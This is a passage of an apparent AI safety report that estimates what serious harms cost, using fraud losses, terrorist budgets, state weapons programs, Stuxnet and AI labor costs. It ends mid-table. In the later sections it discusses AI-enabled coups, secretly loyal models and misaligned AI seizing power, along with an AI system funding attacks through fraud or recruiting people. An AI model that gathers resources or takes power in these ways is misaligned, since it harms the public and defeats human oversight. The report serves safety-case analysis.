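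Most email frauds are much smaller than the Rimasauskas case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Man Sentenced To 66 Months In Prison* describes a group that targeted thousands of people around the world and caused just over $2.5 million in losses. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, losses averaged $250 to $1,250 per person targeted. That is still a high return on an email, but this case is a more realistic guide to what a newcomer could expect.

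### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims, mostly Americans. According to SecurityWeek, it received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses totaling $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion of those losses to online fraud and the rest to other internet crime.

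The FBI lists investment fraud separately from business email compromise, in which a fraudster pretends to be a supplier, executive or other trusted contact to get a company to send money. Rimasauskas's fraud was a business email compromise.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Reported losses | Share of all reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | 41% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | 14% |
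| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | 10% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | 4% |

Investment fraud accounted for 72,984 complaints, so the average reported loss was about $118,000. This is well above the $72,000 per victim in the Brooklyn case, perhaps because people who lose small sums often don't report the loss. The FBI's totals are probably too low for the same reason, and they also depend on victims' own accounts of their losses.

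The FBI counted AI-enabled fraud for the first time in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, about 4% of the total. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, so the true share could be much higher.

### A simple model of fraud

The losses from a fraud can be written as

loss = *N* × *r* × *c* × *L*

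where *N* is the number of people contacted, *r* is the share who reply, *c* is the share of those who end up paying, and *L* is the average loss of those who pay. The cost to the fraudster is

cost = *h* × *w* + *a* + *m*

where *h* is hours worked, *w* is the hourly wage, *a* is the cost of accounts and *m* is the launderers' fee.

Scammers do not publish their reply and conversion rates, but dividing a worker's yearly takings by the average loss per victim gives the number of paying victims each worker needs. If a compound worker takes in $128,000 a year and the average victim loses $72,000, as in the Brooklyn case, each worker needs 1.8 paying victims a year. With the FBI's average loss of $118,000, each needs 1.1.

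A worker who approached 50 new people a day for 300 days would contact 15,000 people a year. Only about one in 8,500 would have to pay. These contact numbers are hypothetical, but they fit the "scattergun" approach that the Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) describes, in which scammers prioritize reaching many people over targeting them carefully.

The compounds pay most workers very little because they hold them captive. A fraudster who had to hire willing staff would pay more, plausibly the $1,000 to $2,000 a month that the ransomware group Conti paid. Suppose each worker also uses 61 accounts, as on the Prince Group's phones, and has to replace all of them every month at $1.02 each.

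| For one worker over one year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from victims | $128,000 | USIP's assumption |
| Average loss per victim | $72,000 | Brooklyn case |
| Paying victims | 1.8 | Calculated from the two figures above |
| Wages | $12,000 to $24,000 | Conti's pay |
| Accounts | $750 | Cambridge prices, replaced monthly |
| Loss per dollar spent, before laundering | 5 to 10 | Calculated |

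As in the Binance theft, the launderers' fee comes out of the stolen money. Even at the higher wage, launderers could take about 80% of the proceeds before the fraud lost money. The calculation leaves out buildings, guards, recruiters and bribes, which would lower the ratio for a compound. A small group working from an apartment could avoid most of those costs.

Wages make up at least 94% of the cost before laundering, and working hours also limit growth. Buying twice as many accounts would cost another $750, but the worker would not have time to talk to twice as many people. If a worker puts in 3,000 hours a year, each paying victim takes about 1,700 hours, nearly all of it spent on people who never pay. Hiring a second worker roughly doubles victims' losses, at least until the fraudsters run out of people with savings who will listen to them. Large-scale investment fraud is therefore a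 resource-gated harm, meaning it becomes much more likely when the attacker has more money, computing power or labor and nothing else changes. The labor constraint would weaken considerably if AI could hold the conversations, and researchers have begun to test whether it can.

Laundering would probably be the next constraint. The Brooklyn network moved about $13.5 million a year, roughly what 105 compound workers take in. In a similar case, described in the IRS's *Two members of Chinese money laundering network charged*, more than a dozen people in New York opened bank accounts in the names of shell companies. Cryptocurrency reduces the need for such helpers, but someone still has to turn the coins into money that is safe to spend.

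In email fraud, the number of hours worked hardly matters, because writing to a thousand companies takes little time. The amount stolen depends much more on whether the company or its bank checks the payment, and on *L*, which ranged from tens of thousands of dollars for an ordinary victim to $99 million for Facebook.

### Can fraud be a catastrophe?

Judged only by total losses, large-scale fraud is already a serious harm. At $64 billion a year, scammers take $1 billion every six days. Two years of losses at the level UNODC estimated for 2025 would total $177 billion to $228 billion, which is about the least that "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could mean.

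But these totals combine the work of many separate groups. UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, told Koroleva that the groups' operating model looks like "corporate franchising", with the same networks selling money laundering, trafficking and stolen data to different criminals. A safety case is about the harm one AI system could cause or contribute to, so the relevant figure is what a single operation would need to reach a threshold.

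In the model, taking $1 billion in a year would require about 7,800 workers and 14,000 victims, and would cost $100 million to $194 million before laundering. The attack on Change Healthcare probably cost far less, between $10,000 and $1 million, and the company lost three times as much as this fraud would take. Fraud is therefore an expensive way to cause $1 billion of damage for someone who has to pay for human labor. Taking $200 billion in a year would require about 1.6 million workers, more than three times USIP's estimate of the whole industry's workforce.

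If the allegations are correct, the Prince Group probably stole more than $1 billion, but it did so over several years and through many separate thefts, which may not meet the single-incident test in California's SB 53. The law covers theft by false pretenses when an AI model commits it without meaningful human supervision, so legislators evidently had fraud by AI in mind. A fraud like Rimasauskas's would be easier to count as one incident, but it would have to be about eight times larger to reach $1 billion.

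There is also a case for treating scattered losses differently, because a sudden loss of $1 billion at one company can stop production or delay medical care for people outside it. Taking the same sum from 14,000 people over a year ruins many of them but doesn't interrupt the work of hospitals and factories. The slower pace also gives banks and police time to respond, although the compounds have survived years of raids because operators move and quickly replace the workers who are freed. A developer who sets a threshold in dollars should therefore state the period over which it counts losses and whether it adds up losses to separate victims. Otherwise, an AI system that made every scammer 10% more productive, adding about $6.4 billion a year to global losses, could pass a safety review because no single theft was large.

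Fraud may matter more to a claim about the resources that serious harms require as a source of money than as a catastrophe in itself. Under USIP's assumption, ten workers would take in about $1.3 million a year, more than RAND's maximum budget for an operation by a well-known criminal group. An AI system that did the work of those ten people and kept only a fifth of the proceeds after laundering would have about $250,000 a year to spend on something else.

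## How much damage have cheap physical attacks done?

The $250,000 a year that such an AI system might keep is far more than most terrorist attacks have cost. It is about 17 times the cost of the London bombings of 2005 and at least half the cost of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But these figures exclude the attackers' labor, which they usually give for free and which may be impossible to buy.

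### September 11

The 9/11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, and Al Qaeda provided nearly all of it. About $300,000 of it passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts and paid mainly for training, living expenses and travel. The 9/11 Commission found that one man in Germany and two in the United Arab Emirates helped the 19 hijackers with money. The first two hijackers arrived in the United States in January 2000, 20 months before the attacks.

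Shortly before the flights, the September 11 hijackers sent back about $26,000 they had not spent and tried to return another $10,000. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the 9/11 Commission's staff as saying that al Qaeda could have replaced any source of funds it lost. The staff estimated al Qaeda's budget at about $30 million a year.

The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2002 that New York City had lost $33 billion to $36 billion in property, cleanup costs and earnings. This roughly measures the direct damage, but it leaves out losses elsewhere, including at the Pentagon. The response cost far more. In 2021 Brown University's Costs of War project estimated the U.S. cost of the wars and security measures that followed at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans.

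| What the ratio compares | Damage | Cost | Damage per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct damage in New York with the cost of the plot | $33 billion to $36 billion | $400,000 to $500,000 | 66,000 to 90,000 |
| Direct damage in New York with al Qaeda's whole budget for two years | $33 billion to $36 billion | $60 million | 550 to 600 |
| The American response with the cost of the plot | $8 trillion | $400,000 to $500,000 | 16 million to 20 million |

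Counting the cost of the response instead of the direct damage raises the ratio more than 200-fold. Direct damage is the better measure of what an attacker can achieve on a given budget, because the US government chose how to respond and al Qaeda could not have bought that response. Some of the security spending may also have prevented later attacks. But a developer who ignored responses would underestimate how much a country can lose to a cheap attack, as Romania's annulled election also suggests.

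Whether the attacks would count as "severe harm" in money under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depends on whether the cost of the response is included. The direct damage in New York is well below the framework's minimum of about $200 billion, while the response cost 40 times that minimum. The attacks qualify either way because they killed nearly 3,000 people, which is enough for "thousands". Attacks that cost half a million dollars to carry out have therefore exceeded the higher of the two thresholds, which none of the cyberattacks reached.

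### The London bombings

On July 7, 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's public transport. The House of Commons' *Report of the official account of the bombings in London* (2006) estimates that the operation cost less than £8,000, including overseas trips, equipment, rent and car hire. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) gives a similar figure of about $15,000. The bombers seem to have started planning in or soon after February 2005.

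Investigators found no sign of outside funding. Mohammad Sidique Khan, who had worked full time for three years, appears to have provided most of the money. He had credit cards and a £10,000 personal loan, which was more than the estimated cost of the operation. He defaulted on the loan.

The full economic loss is less certain. Rediff, an Indian news site, reports that the combined cost of the rescue and the losses to London's businesses and tourism came to "many hundreds of millions of pounds". The inquests into the 52 deaths, also part of the response, cost £4.6 million according to The Independent, at least 575 times as much as the attack.

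By deaths alone, an attack that cost about $15,000 passed the casualty threshold in California's SB 53.

### How European cells paid for their plots

The best systematic evidence comes from *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Between 1994 and 2013, 110 jihadist cells were behind 123 known plots in Western Europe. Oftedal used court papers and news reports to estimate how much 40 of these cells had spent, choosing the cells whose plots were best documented.

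| Estimated cost | Cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, because the authorities intervened first | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Impossible to estimate | 2 |

Three quarters of the cells spent less than $10,000. Excluding the three that had spent nothing and the two without an estimate, the share was 77% (27 of 35). These figures are somewhat too low because Oftedal left out food and housing and, for foiled plots, counted only what the cell had spent by the time the authorities intervened. The cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger organizations had paid for.

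Some of the estimates are also disputed. The Washington Institute puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people, at about $10,000, while Oftedal puts it above $20,000.

Of the 40 cells, 58% got money from members' wages, welfare payments or savings, 28% from theft or robbery, and 28% from illegal trade in goods such as drugs and cars. Many cells had several sources. Only about a quarter received support from an international terrorist network, and in some of these cases Oftedal had no direct evidence of payments but assumed support because the cell had close ties to such a network. Nearly half the cells, 19 in all, funded themselves entirely. None of the cells from before 2002 did so, compared with 61% of those from 2008 to 2013.

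In almost a third of the cases, however, Oftedal found signs that the cell or one of its members lacked money. One cell in Birmingham collected more than £13,000 in a charity's name and then lost £9,000 of it trading currencies. According to earlier research, a lack of money also partly explains the limited damage from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. These cases are the best support here for the resource claim, but the sums were often tiny, and one man who was supposed to blow up an airliner said he could not have afforded the plane ticket himself.

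### Plots that failed

London and September 11 are famous successes, and Oftedal's study allows a rough correction for plots that failed. Of the 19 cells that paid for everything themselves, 53% (about 10) carried out an attack. Of the 19 that had some outside support, 21% (about 4) did. In total, about 14 of the 38 cells, or 37%, carried out an attack.

The true rate is probably lower, because attacks leave more evidence than plots that are never carried out. If none of the 70 less well-documented cells carried out an attack, the rate for all 110 would be about 13%. That figure still excludes groups that gave up before anyone noticed them.

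Attackers who carry out their plans can also fail to hurt anyone. In 2007 two men, a doctor and an engineer, tried to bomb central London and then Glasgow airport. Oftedal estimates that they spent £7,000 to £8,000, about as much as the 2005 London bombers. Their bombs failed to explode, and the only person who died was one of the attackers. Having far more money does not guarantee more deaths either. The wealthy Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed fewer people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway than the 2005 London bombers did.

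About 38% of attacks in the worldwide data that Clauset and colleagues used killed or injured someone. If that rate also held for the European cells, between 5% and 14% of their plots would have hurt anyone. At $10,000 per plot, each harmful attack would then have cost between $70,000 and $200,000, including the money spent on failed plots. Most of those attacks would have killed only a few people, so an attack on the scale of London would cost much more on average. The calculation is crude because the worldwide data include many attacks on property that were never meant to hurt anyone.

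Money is a poor measure of how hard these attacks are. An attacker would need between 7 and 20 cells for each harmful attack, and could not use the same people again, because those who fail are usually dead or in prison. Many criminals could raise $200,000, but finding 20 groups of people willing to kill strangers is much harder.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Security Service used small drones to attack Russian bombers and other military aircraft at bases as far away as Siberia. Although this was an act of war, it is one of the clearest recent cases of cheap equipment destroying expensive property.

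Bremmer (2025), in *$300 Ukrainian drones vs. $100 million Russian bombers*, puts the price of each drone used in Operation Spider's Web at $300. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives $600 to $1,000, and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives about $2,000. At those prices, the 117 drones Ukraine launched cost between $35,000 and $234,000 in total. CSIS reports that about 150 had been smuggled into Russia, which would raise the upper figure to $300,000.

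The labor probably cost far more than the drones. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* describes more than a year and a half of secret preparation. Nobody has published the number of staff, but 100 people paid $20,000 a year for 18 months would have cost $3 million, at least ten times as much as the drones. The operation also had the support of a state's intelligence and logistics.

The damage is disputed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft and left most of them beyond repair. A NATO official cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) agreed that about 40 were damaged, but thought that as few as 10 were destroyed. According to Air Data News, US officials estimated that no more than 20 were hit and about 10 were destroyed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images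 confirmed 15 losses. Russia seems to have lost at least 10 aircraft.

The estimates in money differ even more. Ukraine claims $7 billion, a source told the BBC $2 billion, and Russia says $26 million, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb to destroy billions of dollars* (2026). Russia admits to losing 11 aircraft, so its figure implies about $2.4 million each. Replacing a long-range bomber would cost far more than that, though the figure might reflect the accounting value of old Soviet aircraft. If each was worth about $100 million, as Bremmer's title suggests, 10 to 15 aircraft would be worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Russia no longer makes some of these models, so their value to its air force may be higher.

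Based on that range, the damage was between 3,300 and 43,000 times the cost of the drones. Adding the hypothetical $3 million for labor lowers the ratio to between 300 and 500. Leaving out labor therefore makes the attack look at least ten times cheaper than it probably was.

### Willing people, physical presence and secrecy

All of these attacks needed people to act in the physical world. The London bombers and the September 11 hijackers acted from conviction and were prepared to die, so their budgets contain no wages. Nobody knows what it would cost to hire someone to do the same, or whether it is possible. An AI system without followers would have to persuade people to share a cause, pay them for work that doesn't require them to die, or trick them.

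Attackers can trick people into helping them. CSIS reports that truck drivers took the Ukrainian drones close to the airfields without knowing what they were carrying. Russia has since charged four drivers, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The investigation has been completed*. The drones needed no pilots on site, and CSIS thinks AI software probably helped the people flying them remotely. But Ukrainian agents still had to prepare the attack inside Russia.

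Offering people money can also work, at least for smaller attacks. *Осужден подросток, который поджег вертолет Ми-8 в Ноябрьске* (Серегина, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, describes two boys aged 13 and 14 who burned a civilian helicopter at a Siberian airport in 2024. Russian investigators say Ukrainian intelligence promised them 4 million rubles and never paid. The fire caused 59 million rubles in damage, and the police caught both boys quickly. The accusation against Ukraine comes only from the Russian side. If it is true, the recruiter didn't need to have the money or anyone else at the airport, and an AI system could make the same kind of promise.

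Secrecy is the one requirement that software could partly meet alone, since a program has no family or neighbors to notice a change in its behavior. It loses much of this advantage once it involves people, who may talk, panic or go to the police. Oftedal thinks self-financed cells carried out more of their plots partly because they were usually small and had no financial links to known terrorists. An AI system that sent a cell money would be providing outside support, and cells with such support carried out only 21% of their plots. However, those plots were more complicated and expensive, which may explain much of the difference.

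## Which harms have needed large budgets or many people?

The claim that serious harms require large resources looks strongest for weapons that only governments have built. The $250,000 that an AI system might keep from a year of fraud would have funded the Manhattan Project for less than two hours in August 1944, its most expensive month.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. The project had produced four bombs by August 1945, including one for a test. The two dropped on Japan killed more than 100,000 people.

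The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce, about 125,000, is the number employed at the peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, notes that this excludes everyone who had already quit or had yet to join. Construction crews at the Hanford site lost about 20% of their workers every month. Allowing for turnover, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250.

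Very little of the Manhattan Project's money went to designing the bomb. Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the nuclear material, accounted for 84% of the spending. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for 4%, and other research and development for another 4%. If an AI system had done all of that research for free, the project would still have cost about 92% as much. The saving might have been somewhat larger, because engineers also had to design the production plants.

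Spies had given the Soviet Union American bomb designs, but this did not save it much labor either. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the first Soviet bomb.

These are the costs of starting from nothing. The four American bombs cost an average of about $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but once the plants were running, each additional bomb cost far less. The expense is therefore an obstacle to a newcomer who has to build the plants. Someone who obtained a finished weapon would avoid that expense, but most people have no access to one.

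### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for more than 60 years. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the program began around 1928 and entered a second phase in about 1972, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest such program any country has undertaken.

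The Soviet bioweapons program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Smithson also reports that in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan worth $1 billion. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total staff at about 70,000.

The two counts agree partly because both rely on Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy head of the program's civilian branch who later moved to the United States. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that Alibek had since won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or his employers, and was seeking more for work against biological terrorism. He had a financial interest in making the threat look large. His figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the Soviet records, which are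 still secret.

More money did not reliably produce better weapons. The researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares several programs in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*:

| Program | Estimated spending | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | About 60 years | Several usable weapons, but little from its most advanced research |
| United States | $700 million | 27 years | A small arsenal |
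| Iraq | Over $80 million in the last five years | 20 years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | Over $30 million | 12 years | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About $10 million | 6 years | No working weapon |

In an earlier article with the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organization and management limited large and small programs alike, and that secrecy made both worse. Soviet scientists, for instance, had orders not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. Reviewing the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), Lynn Eden notes that Soviet staff sometimes faked results, and asks whether the book's argument will still hold with newer laboratory tools.

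The Soviet total is a poor guide to the minimum a biological attack would require. The program prepared many weapons for a major war and wasted a good part of its budget. It also never caused a disaster on the scale it prepared for. The deaths most clearly linked to it, at least 66 in Sverdlovsk in 1979, resulted from an accident.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has officially admitted this.

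Estimates of Stuxnet's development cost differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that a core team of five to ten people developed it in six months. At $200,000 per person-year, those 2.5 to 5 person-years of work would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) relays a report by the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to develop. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley doubts the $1 billion figure, and one of his readers suggests that it came from a 2011 interview with Michael Hayden, a former CIA director.

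The estimates may differ partly because they cover different work. Symantec estimated the size of the core team that developed the program, which excludes the spies who learned what equipment the Iranian plant contained and the Dutch agent who, according to Volkskrant, helped get Stuxnet inside. On RAND's scale of attackers, the programming alone would fit a criminal group's budget, while $1 billion is the largest budget RAND assumes for a leading state.

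Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, estimates in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, 2013). The attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary unreliability, so they had to build a working copy of part of the plant. If Langner is right, attackers who didn't mind being noticed could have developed a destructive program for less than half the price.

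Aiming Stuxnet at a single plant was also expensive. Its makers would have gained nothing from damaging a different factory, whereas NotPetya could do its damage at any company with vulnerable computers. Stuxnet's makers had to know their target in detail and test the program beforehand, because a mistake could have exposed the operation before it did much harm.

A developer could therefore argue with some confidence that a system with little money could not have carried out Stuxnet the way its makers did. The argument would not cover industrial sabotage in general. Langner warned that later attackers might not accept the same constraints, and so might not need a state's resources.

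### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo spent about 700 times as much on biological weapons as the London bombers spent on their attack, but the weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. The most detailed account, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with senior members of the sect, some of them on death row.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the sect's resources. The sect began as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties, had offices in three other countries and bought a military helicopter. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. This defeat seems to have turned its leader, Shoko Asahara, toward mass killing.

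The head of the biological program had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The group tried two agents over several years and failed with both. Richard Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), emphasized the need for hands-on laboratory experience. Bleek adds that solving one problem would probably not have helped, because the group was likely to fail at the next stage. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

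The sect's chemical weapon attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. This probably exceeded the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, which counts serious injuries, but fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

Aum's failure is reassuring about biological weapons, but it does little to support the resource claim, because the sect had the resources and lacked the skill. Bleek also thinks the sect failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult. A more competent group with the same budget might have done better, but we can't tell how much better from a single case.

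The anthrax letters are nearly the reverse of this case. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at an army research institute, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He had died in 2008, before any trial.

If this is correct, one trained person inside a government laboratory did what Aum could not do with $10 million. He may have spent almost nothing, since the government already paid for the laboratory and employed him there. An outsider would have had to replace both the laboratory and the training, and money alone would not have secured a job at the institute.

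It is not certain that Ivins was responsible. The FBI matched the spores in the letters to spores in his laboratory, but a scientific committee that reviewed the evidence found that the genetic analysis "did not definitively demonstrate" the link (The Washington Times, 2011). In the committee's view, the science alone could not prove he was the attacker (KUNC, *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case*, 2011). The committee made no finding on his guilt and had not seen classified material (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*). The Justice Department replied that its case rested on the whole investigation. If someone else sent the letters, nobody knows how much money or help that person had.

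### Coups and mass violence

A coup may not cost its plotters much money, because they usually use soldiers and weapons the state has already paid for. But they need other people to obey, or at least to stand aside. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but its members voted against the declaration within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders without much effort.

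Mass killing has sometimes needed far more people than a coup. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least 500,000 people died. That is two or three deaths per participant, using the lowest death toll. Many of the killers used machetes and clubs, so the genocide required little equipment but a huge amount of labor.

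In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse orders. If AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can replace those people with systems that always obey. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

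Davidson and his coauthors describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to her, and the loyalty might go unnoticed until the armed forces relied on those models. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable models to themselves, which would give them an advantage over potential opponents in planning, hacking and weapons development.

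Software cannot occupy a parliament, so people plotting a coup will still need soldiers until armies have large numbers of autonomous weapons. Many people would have to approve, build and deploy those weapons, but they would think they were strengthening their country's defense and would have no reason to refuse. The need for their cooperation would therefore no longer be a check on the plotters.

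Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. If several companies and branches of government had similar models, none would gain much advantage. Davidson and his coauthors largely accept this and recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that developers share access to their best models. The objection is weaker if one developer gets far ahead, which could happen if its models speed up its own research.

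The plotters might also fail to control their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online post about the paper, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use people to keep them in check. This is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it does not make an attempted coup any safer for everyone else.

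A misaligned AI that already ran part of an army would not need to buy weapons or recruit soldiers, since the state would have provided both. To rule out a coup in a safety case, a developer would therefore have to show that nobody had given the AI control of military forces, because showing that it had no money would not be enough.

### Precision, production and holding power

The cheap attacks mostly succeeded because the attackers could accept whatever damage they caused. An attacker who needs to damage one particular machine, at a chosen time and without anyone noticing, has to pay for intelligence on the target and for testing. Much of this is skilled computer work, so it is the expense AI seems most likely to reduce.

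Attackers with small budgets also relied on things that other people had already made. The September 11 hijackers used airliners, and WannaCry's makers used an American exploit. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce fissile material, which nobody could buy. AI could help design such plants, but someone would still have to build and run them, and they would be hard to hide. A lack of resources is therefore a much better safeguard against harms that require large-scale physical production than against hacking or fraud.

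Seizing a country is different because the work continues after the first day. The September 11 attacks needed 19 hijackers for one morning, but a new regime has to keep control of the army, the police and the power supply for years, and people who were too surprised to resist at first may resist later. How much this need for continued labor protects against an AI system depends more on how much of the work governments have already handed over to AI than on the system's own budget.

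## What does the same work cost when AI does it?

Wages were probably the largest expense for both the Russian troll factory and the investment scammers, and RAND's budgets for cyberattacks consist mostly of estimated labor costs. If AI can do this work for much less, past budgets overstate what a future attacker would need to spend.

Both people and models often fail, so a fair comparison looks at the cost of a success:

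AI cost per success = (tokens × price per token + human review) ÷ AI success rate

human cost per success = (hours × hourly wage) ÷ human success rate

In the earlier example of a model that succeeds one time in four, a finished job cost $80 in tokens, compared with $600 for a person. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend half an hour checking each attempt raises the AI's cost to $140. The AI stays cheaper than the person unless checking each attempt takes more than about four hours and 20 minutes.

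The formula assumes that an attacker can try again after failing, which is often false. A failed break-in may alert the target, and a model that always gets stuck at the same point will never succeed, however many attempts the attacker buys. The savings also depend on the wages that AI replaces. Conti's salaries of $1,000 to $2,000 a month come to between $6 and $13 an hour for full-time work, so a criminal group may save very little by using AI that would save an American company a lot of money.

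### Musser's model of propaganda costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early attempt to apply this formula to propaganda. It used job advertisements and news reports about Russian troll factories to estimate that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

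A short post is about 40 tokens. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, and its competitor Cohere charged $15, so the tokens for one post cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024. If nobody checked the output, using AI was already far cheaper than paying a writer.

Musser thought most propagandists would want a person to approve each post, at least when quality mattered. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, *IC* the inference cost of a draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. AI then saves money if

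(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) ÷ *p* < *w*/*L*

Inference costs so little compared with labor that this condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. For example, if a reviewer is five times as fast as a writer, AI saves money when more than one draft in five is usable.

Nobody had measured *α* for propaganda, so Musser used studies of programmers to set a range of 2 to 10. He drew 10,000 random combinations of values and found that AI broke even, on average, when about 25% of drafts were usable. A very reliable model would cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. If 75% of drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save more than $3 million.

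Cheaper tokens hardly change this result because most of the cost is review, at about 9 cents per draft with Musser's average values. If three quarters of drafts are usable, a finished post costs 12.1 cents when tokens cost $60 per million and 11.8 cents when they cost $5. The larger change since 2023 is that models write much better, so an operator has less reason to pay a reviewer. Without a reviewer, a post costs only the price of its 40 tokens, which is $0.0002 at $5 per million, or about 1/2,200 of what the average writer costs per post.

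Musser also estimated how much an AI company could raise these costs by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. He assumed each closure would take up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. Catching fewer than one post in 1,000 would make almost no difference, while catching one in ten would remove the incentive to use the model. But if an open-weight model were 90% as good, propagandists could switch to it, and monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, or less than 2.5 cents a post.

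### Replacing 400 writers

Consider a hypothetical troll factory with 400 writers who each produce 50 posts a day. Allow 1,000 tokens per post instead of 40, because the model also has to read its instructions and the conversation it is joining. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens:

400 × 50 × 1,000 = 20 million tokens a day

20 × $5 = $100 a day, or $36,500 a year

At the wages Musser found, 400 people working eight hours a day would cost between $4,500 and $30,500 a day, or $1.6 million to $11.1 million a year. The top of that range is close to Project Lakhta's whole budget.

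The $5 price is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated what 100 million tokens cost with three newer models: about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

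| Price per million tokens | Where the price comes from | Cost of 20 million tokens a day, per year |
|---|---|---|
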